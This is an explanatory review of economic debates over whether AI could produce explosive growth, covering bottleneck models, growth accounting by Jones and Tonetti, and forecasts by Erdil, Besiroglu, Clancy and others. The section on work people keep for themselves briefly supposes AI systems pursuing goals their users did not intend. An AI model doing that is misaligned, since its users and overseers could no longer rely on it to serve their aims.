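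Their other reply is that the gains come late. When σ is below one, each task that machines take over removes a tighter bottleneck than the last. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and machines are unlimited. Output is then proportional to 1/f². It quadruples as f falls from 100% to 50%, which takes 50 years at an average growth rate of 2.8% a year. The fall from 10% to 5% also quadruples output, but in five years, at 32% a year. Annual growth first passes 30% when f falls from 8% to 7%.

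This reply works only if automation keeps up its pace on the hardest tasks until almost none are left. Automating one percentage point of all tasks each year means automating 1% of the remaining tasks in the first year but 20% of them when five points are left. If people automated a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would stay at about 2%, as in the main example of Aghion and colleagues. If automation stopped with f at 25% and σ at one-third, growth would be only about 6% in the final year. So the late burst of growth is a good answer to someone who expects full automation to come slowly, but not to someone who expects a large part of human work to remain.

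### Work that people keep for themselves

People might keep doing some tasks even if machines could do them. Companies may need people to check the results if AI systems invent facts or pursue goals that their users did not intend. People may also choose to keep making important decisions themselves. Both would raise f. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that an f of 25% and a σ of about one-third could plausibly block explosive growth, but they think both values are unfavourable. They rate the chance that such problems will prevent explosive growth as "unlikely", which they define as a probability of 10% to 33%.

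Consumers may also prefer that people do some of the work. Spectators still follow human chess tournaments, for example, although computers have long played better than any person. To estimate how much this preference could matter, Erdil and Besiroglu use a CES function that combines consumer goods instead of tasks. GDP then grows in step with consumers' satisfaction, and the formula for the rise in GDP is the same as before. They consider it realistic that 5% to 10% of today's tasks would have value only if people did them, with a σ of 0.7. GDP could then rise 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold. With the pessimistic values of 25% for the share of tasks and one-third for σ, it would still rise 8-fold.

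When they discussed human oversight, they thought the same pair of values might block explosive growth. Both judgements can be right, because growth would be explosive only if the 8-fold rise took less than about eight years. They put the probability that consumer preferences would block explosive growth at only 1% to 10%. They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively if GDP did not, and that AI systems might one day own property and buy things without sharing the preference for humans.

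In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Samuel Hammond gives a reason to expect a higher f. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington, DC, earned over $17 an hour plus tips, compared with average wages of $2 to $3 an hour in India. Hammond concludes that as incomes rise, people pay for human service even where it is not essential. Erdil and Besiroglu base f on today's tasks and hold it fixed, so their calculation leaves out the possibility that people will want more human service as they get richer. If they do, the 5% to 10% is too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

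### Overall odds and objections

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and rated five as unlikely to prevent it and four as very unlikely to. If the objections were independent, those ratings would imply a 9% to 57% probability of explosive growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be positively correlated, because several depend on a low σ and because powerful AI would help people get around many bottlenecks at once. This makes it less likely that at least one objection would prevent explosive growth. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, if AI arrives that can do most or all tasks. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

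Hammond thinks the models are too fragile for such forecasts. In the simplest version, growth is steady only if returns to capital are exactly constant, and slightly lower or higher returns make it fade or explode. Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall towards zero as society adds more AI researchers, and doubts that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and what it has learned about pizza may not help it make them.

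These criticisms apply to the feedback between output, research and investment, which the calculation for partial automation does not use. Hammond's point that extra goods may add little value for consumers is more relevant, since even a collector with a garage full of cars has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Hammond also doubts that institutions could survive explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu had cited China's growth of 10% to 15% a year as a precedent, but China was catching up from a low base. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, possibly dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long. A level effect also raises growth only temporarily, so much of this disagreement is about the effect's size and speed.

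Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu debated the same question in *The Great Inflection*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, or roughly 20% a year. An 8-fold rise over ten years would meet this definition but not the 30% threshold. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20% if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put it at 65%, and argued that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if AI could never do 25% of tasks. By the formula, a rise of that size requires a σ between about 0.4 and 0.7.

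Clancy replied that machines had already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who calculated by hand. Growth had stayed steady, he said, even though society could build as many of those machines as it liked, the workers moved to other jobs, and there was always an incentive to automate the remaining work. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required costly reorganisation, whereas general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also argued that investment can expand computing power much faster than it can expand human ingenuity.

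The historical record is strong evidence of the usual pace of automation but weaker evidence of how high the ceiling on output is. In the example where automation advances by one percentage point a year, growth also averages less than 3% over the first 50 years. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete.

Clancy doubted that it would accelerate enough, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, experiments take time to run, and an AI may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice. Drug approvals and professional licences would cause further delays. Besiroglu replied that researchers could launch many test rockets at once, and that simulations could replace some experiments. A scarce material would be a serious obstacle only if it were vital, hard to replace and impossible to produce in much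 larger amounts. Besiroglu was less sure about regulation, but thought governments would face heavy pressure to relax it because so much money was at stake.

Clancy claimed only that these obstacles would add up, not that any one would be enough. Ten obstacles that each left 2.5% of tasks to humans would leave f at 25%. Clancy also found many of Besiroglu's answers speculative. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered anything from 25% to 75% a reasonable estimate.

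## Historical growth accounting and simulations of the future

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

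Bottlenecks would explain this record, but so would another account Jones gave in an interview published by McDowell (2026). Each great technology may run out of easy improvements, so that growth would have fallen below 2% if the next one had not come along. AI might then be the latest invention to keep growth where it is. Jones calls this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody knows how the economy would have grown without electricity. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay expects AI to have a small effect on total growth for at least a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

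### Uneven progress across industries

If bottlenecks slow growth, their effect should be visible in industries whose suppliers improve at very different speeds. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, looked for this effect in 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. They give the example of the electric car, which better engine software and safety sensors could not produce while batteries were heavy and slow to charge. The Toyota Prius of 1997 still relied mainly on petrol, and only lithium-ion batteries made fully electric cars practical for the mass market.

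Acemoglu and colleagues found that when the variance of TFP growth among an industry's suppliers doubled, the industry's own TFP growth was about 0.9 percentage points a year lower. Because shocks shared by suppliers and customers might explain this, the researchers also used technological opportunities outside the United States to predict the variance, and got similar results. They estimated that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level.

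If uneven innovation among suppliers slows growth, rapid progress confined to software could do less for growth than slower progress across many industries. Growth would also speed up when an innovation removes a bottleneck, as the lithium-ion battery did. But the finding of a harmful effect may depend on the data. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (Fernald and Piga, 2023) repeated the analysis with better but less detailed industry figures and found that uneven innovation among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. It calls the harmful effect "an intriguing conjecture".

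### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the contribution of automation itself. In their framework, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. TFP growth is then

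people's improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

People's improvement is the growth in how much of a given task a worker can do, plus any gains unrelated to machines, such as better allocation of resources. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people.

According to official statistics, TFP in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. These statistics don't record which tasks firms automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector and estimate, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each one. Averaged over all tasks, the estimates imply that the unautomated share, f, fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

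Effective labour per worker grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points of this, which leaves −0.1% a year for improvement in people themselves. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce the observed TFP growth. The negative figure for people is less surprising given that the statistics already subtract the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

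They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Machine work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would have applied to a shrinking part of the economy, so 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. For motor vehicles, with automation frozen in 1987, the loss is 57%, and for retail it is 50%.

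These results support the mechanism behind the Baumol objection, because improving a fixed set of tasks brings less and less growth. They also support the case for explosive growth, since they imply that growth depends on how quickly automation spreads. The thought experiment assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast with far fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is doubtful.

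The estimates for private business also change a great deal with the inputs:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's improvement, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

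A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The entries are upper and lower limits because Jones and Tonetti assume only that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The last column matters most because the machines' lead almost vanishes if firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The lost growth cannot exceed capital's share times that lead, so the method could then show a loss of at most about 5%. Jones and Tonetti have not yet calculated margins of error for the ChatGPT figures, though they plan to repeat the exercise many times. The 1.7% figure may also be too high. They asked only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, and they treat later work, such as repairing computers, as a new way of doing an old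 task. If people do much of that newer work, automation has been slower than the lists suggest.

The main estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' lead at five points or more. Balsinde (2026), a summary of their February talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87% comes from the March draft, which still includes a warning that the numbers may change.

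### Simulating the next century

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation and research feed each other. A constant share of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. The simulations start in 2020 and differ in how fast machines improve:

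| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady growth. They run each case with three endings: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. On past trends, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines improve as computers did, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks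 always need people.

The strength of the feedback determines what happens in the third case, where the human share only approaches zero. Jones and Tonetti summarise it in a number, Φ, and give a shortcut for it:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%,

where x is the share of remaining tasks automated each year at the start, 0.5% is people's improvement and 3% is the initial growth of total output. If Φ is below one, growth of income per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. If it is above one, growth explodes. The full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95 for private business. With population growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. For computers, Φ is about 2.

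So the past-trends case is very close to the line between steady and explosive growth. By the shortcut, raising x from 1.7% to 1.8% would cross it, and the ChatGPT estimates are nowhere near that precise. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the distant future. Its finding of a slow start is more reliable, because feedback just above one takes almost as long to build as feedback just below it.

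The computer case begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate, so its dates are better read as durations. The explosion comes roughly 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as computers did. A simpler equation with the same Φ gives 23 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the longer delay in the computer case to weak links. Even in the simpler equation, growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, only about three years before output becomes infinite.

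Later versions of the simulations project faster growth in the computer case. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate reaches 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%, and income per person is 23.5 times its old trend by about 2050, compared with 7.4 times in the March version. The past-trends case hardly changes. Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, described the paper in July as using a σ of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2% a year. A lower σ weakens the feedback, so the faster growth must come from other changes to the model.

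Jones does not regard these results as a case against AI transforming the economy. In the interview that McDowell published, he said he saw no reason growth could not be significantly faster within 25 years, though he doubted this would happen in three or five. He also pointed out that the model's weak links are always people, but land and natural resources could be weak links too.

### Whether the historical pace will last

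Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor attributes it to different views about how fast automation will proceed. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect.

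McCluskey also attributes their slow growth almost entirely to the low σ rather than the automation rate, but their own shortcut suggests that the automation rate matters more. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ from about 1 to 1.3, while raising the automation rate from 1.7% to the computer industry's 4.2% lifts it to about 2.2. This helps McCluskey's main argument, because it makes the pace of automation more important to forecast than σ.

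In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, disputed the bottleneck objection's premise that some tasks essential to growth must always be done by humans. If he is right, growth will not stay at 3% permanently. Whether explosive growth comes in the 2030s or the next century would still depend on when the last essential tasks are automated, which his claim does not establish.

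Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which Jones and Tonetti list among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth, bases the pace of automation on computing instead of historical trends. Investment in chips and research increases the effective computation available to AI, and AI takes over more tasks as it grows. Tasks are complements here too, but faster growth funds more computing, so f can fall much faster than it has since 1950. The model's forecast therefore depends on how much computation the hardest tasks require, for which there is no historical series like the one Jones and Tonetti built.

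### Software, robots and the remaining tasks

The best current measurements concern work on computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

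This is far faster than anything in the historical data, but most of METR's tasks involve software. Epoch AI estimates that people could do about 34% of tasks remotely, which gives an idea of how much such ability could automate on its own. If AI took over all of those tasks over ten years, it would automate about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, close to the historical pace of the computer industry. The faster simulation would then be a reasonable guide for a decade. After that, two-thirds of today's human tasks would be left, and automation would stall unless machines could do physical work.

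Bayesian Investor's forecast that machines will outperform people at the essential tasks by about 2030 depends on robots. McCluskey argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing power, while the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. He cites two robot-learning systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, as signs that good software can make up for clumsy hardware. This argument concerns what robots could learn, and does not yet show that they can do a full day's work in unfamiliar buildings at a competitive cost. In the interview that McDowell published, Jones gave the example of car factories, where robot arms do much of the assembly but people still thread the wiring through holes in the metal.

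Driving is the physical task with the longest record. Jones notes that DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its race for driverless cars more than 20 years ago, in 2005. Waymo now gives over half a million driverless rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Over 270 million miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure. Machines can clearly learn a difficult physical task and outperform people at most of it, but unusual situations took longer to learn, and an essential task still needs a person to handle them.

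Better software could shorten this process for other tasks. AI might design robots and test them in simulation, and Jones suggests that perhaps a decade of such iteration could produce very good ones. Progress on METR's tasks is good evidence that the design work will speed up, but weaker evidence about how quickly factories can build the robots or how many failures engineers will find only after the robots are in use.

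Ege Erdil, whose 2023 paper with Besiroglu defended explosive growth, still expects this to take longer than McCluskey does. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. To automate even 90% of today's human tasks by 2040, firms would have to automate about 15% of the remaining ones every year. That is roughly nine times the pace that Jones and Tonetti measured for private business since 1950, and three to four times the pace in computers. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, if automation went that fast, the supply of machines would limit growth before the supply of workers did.
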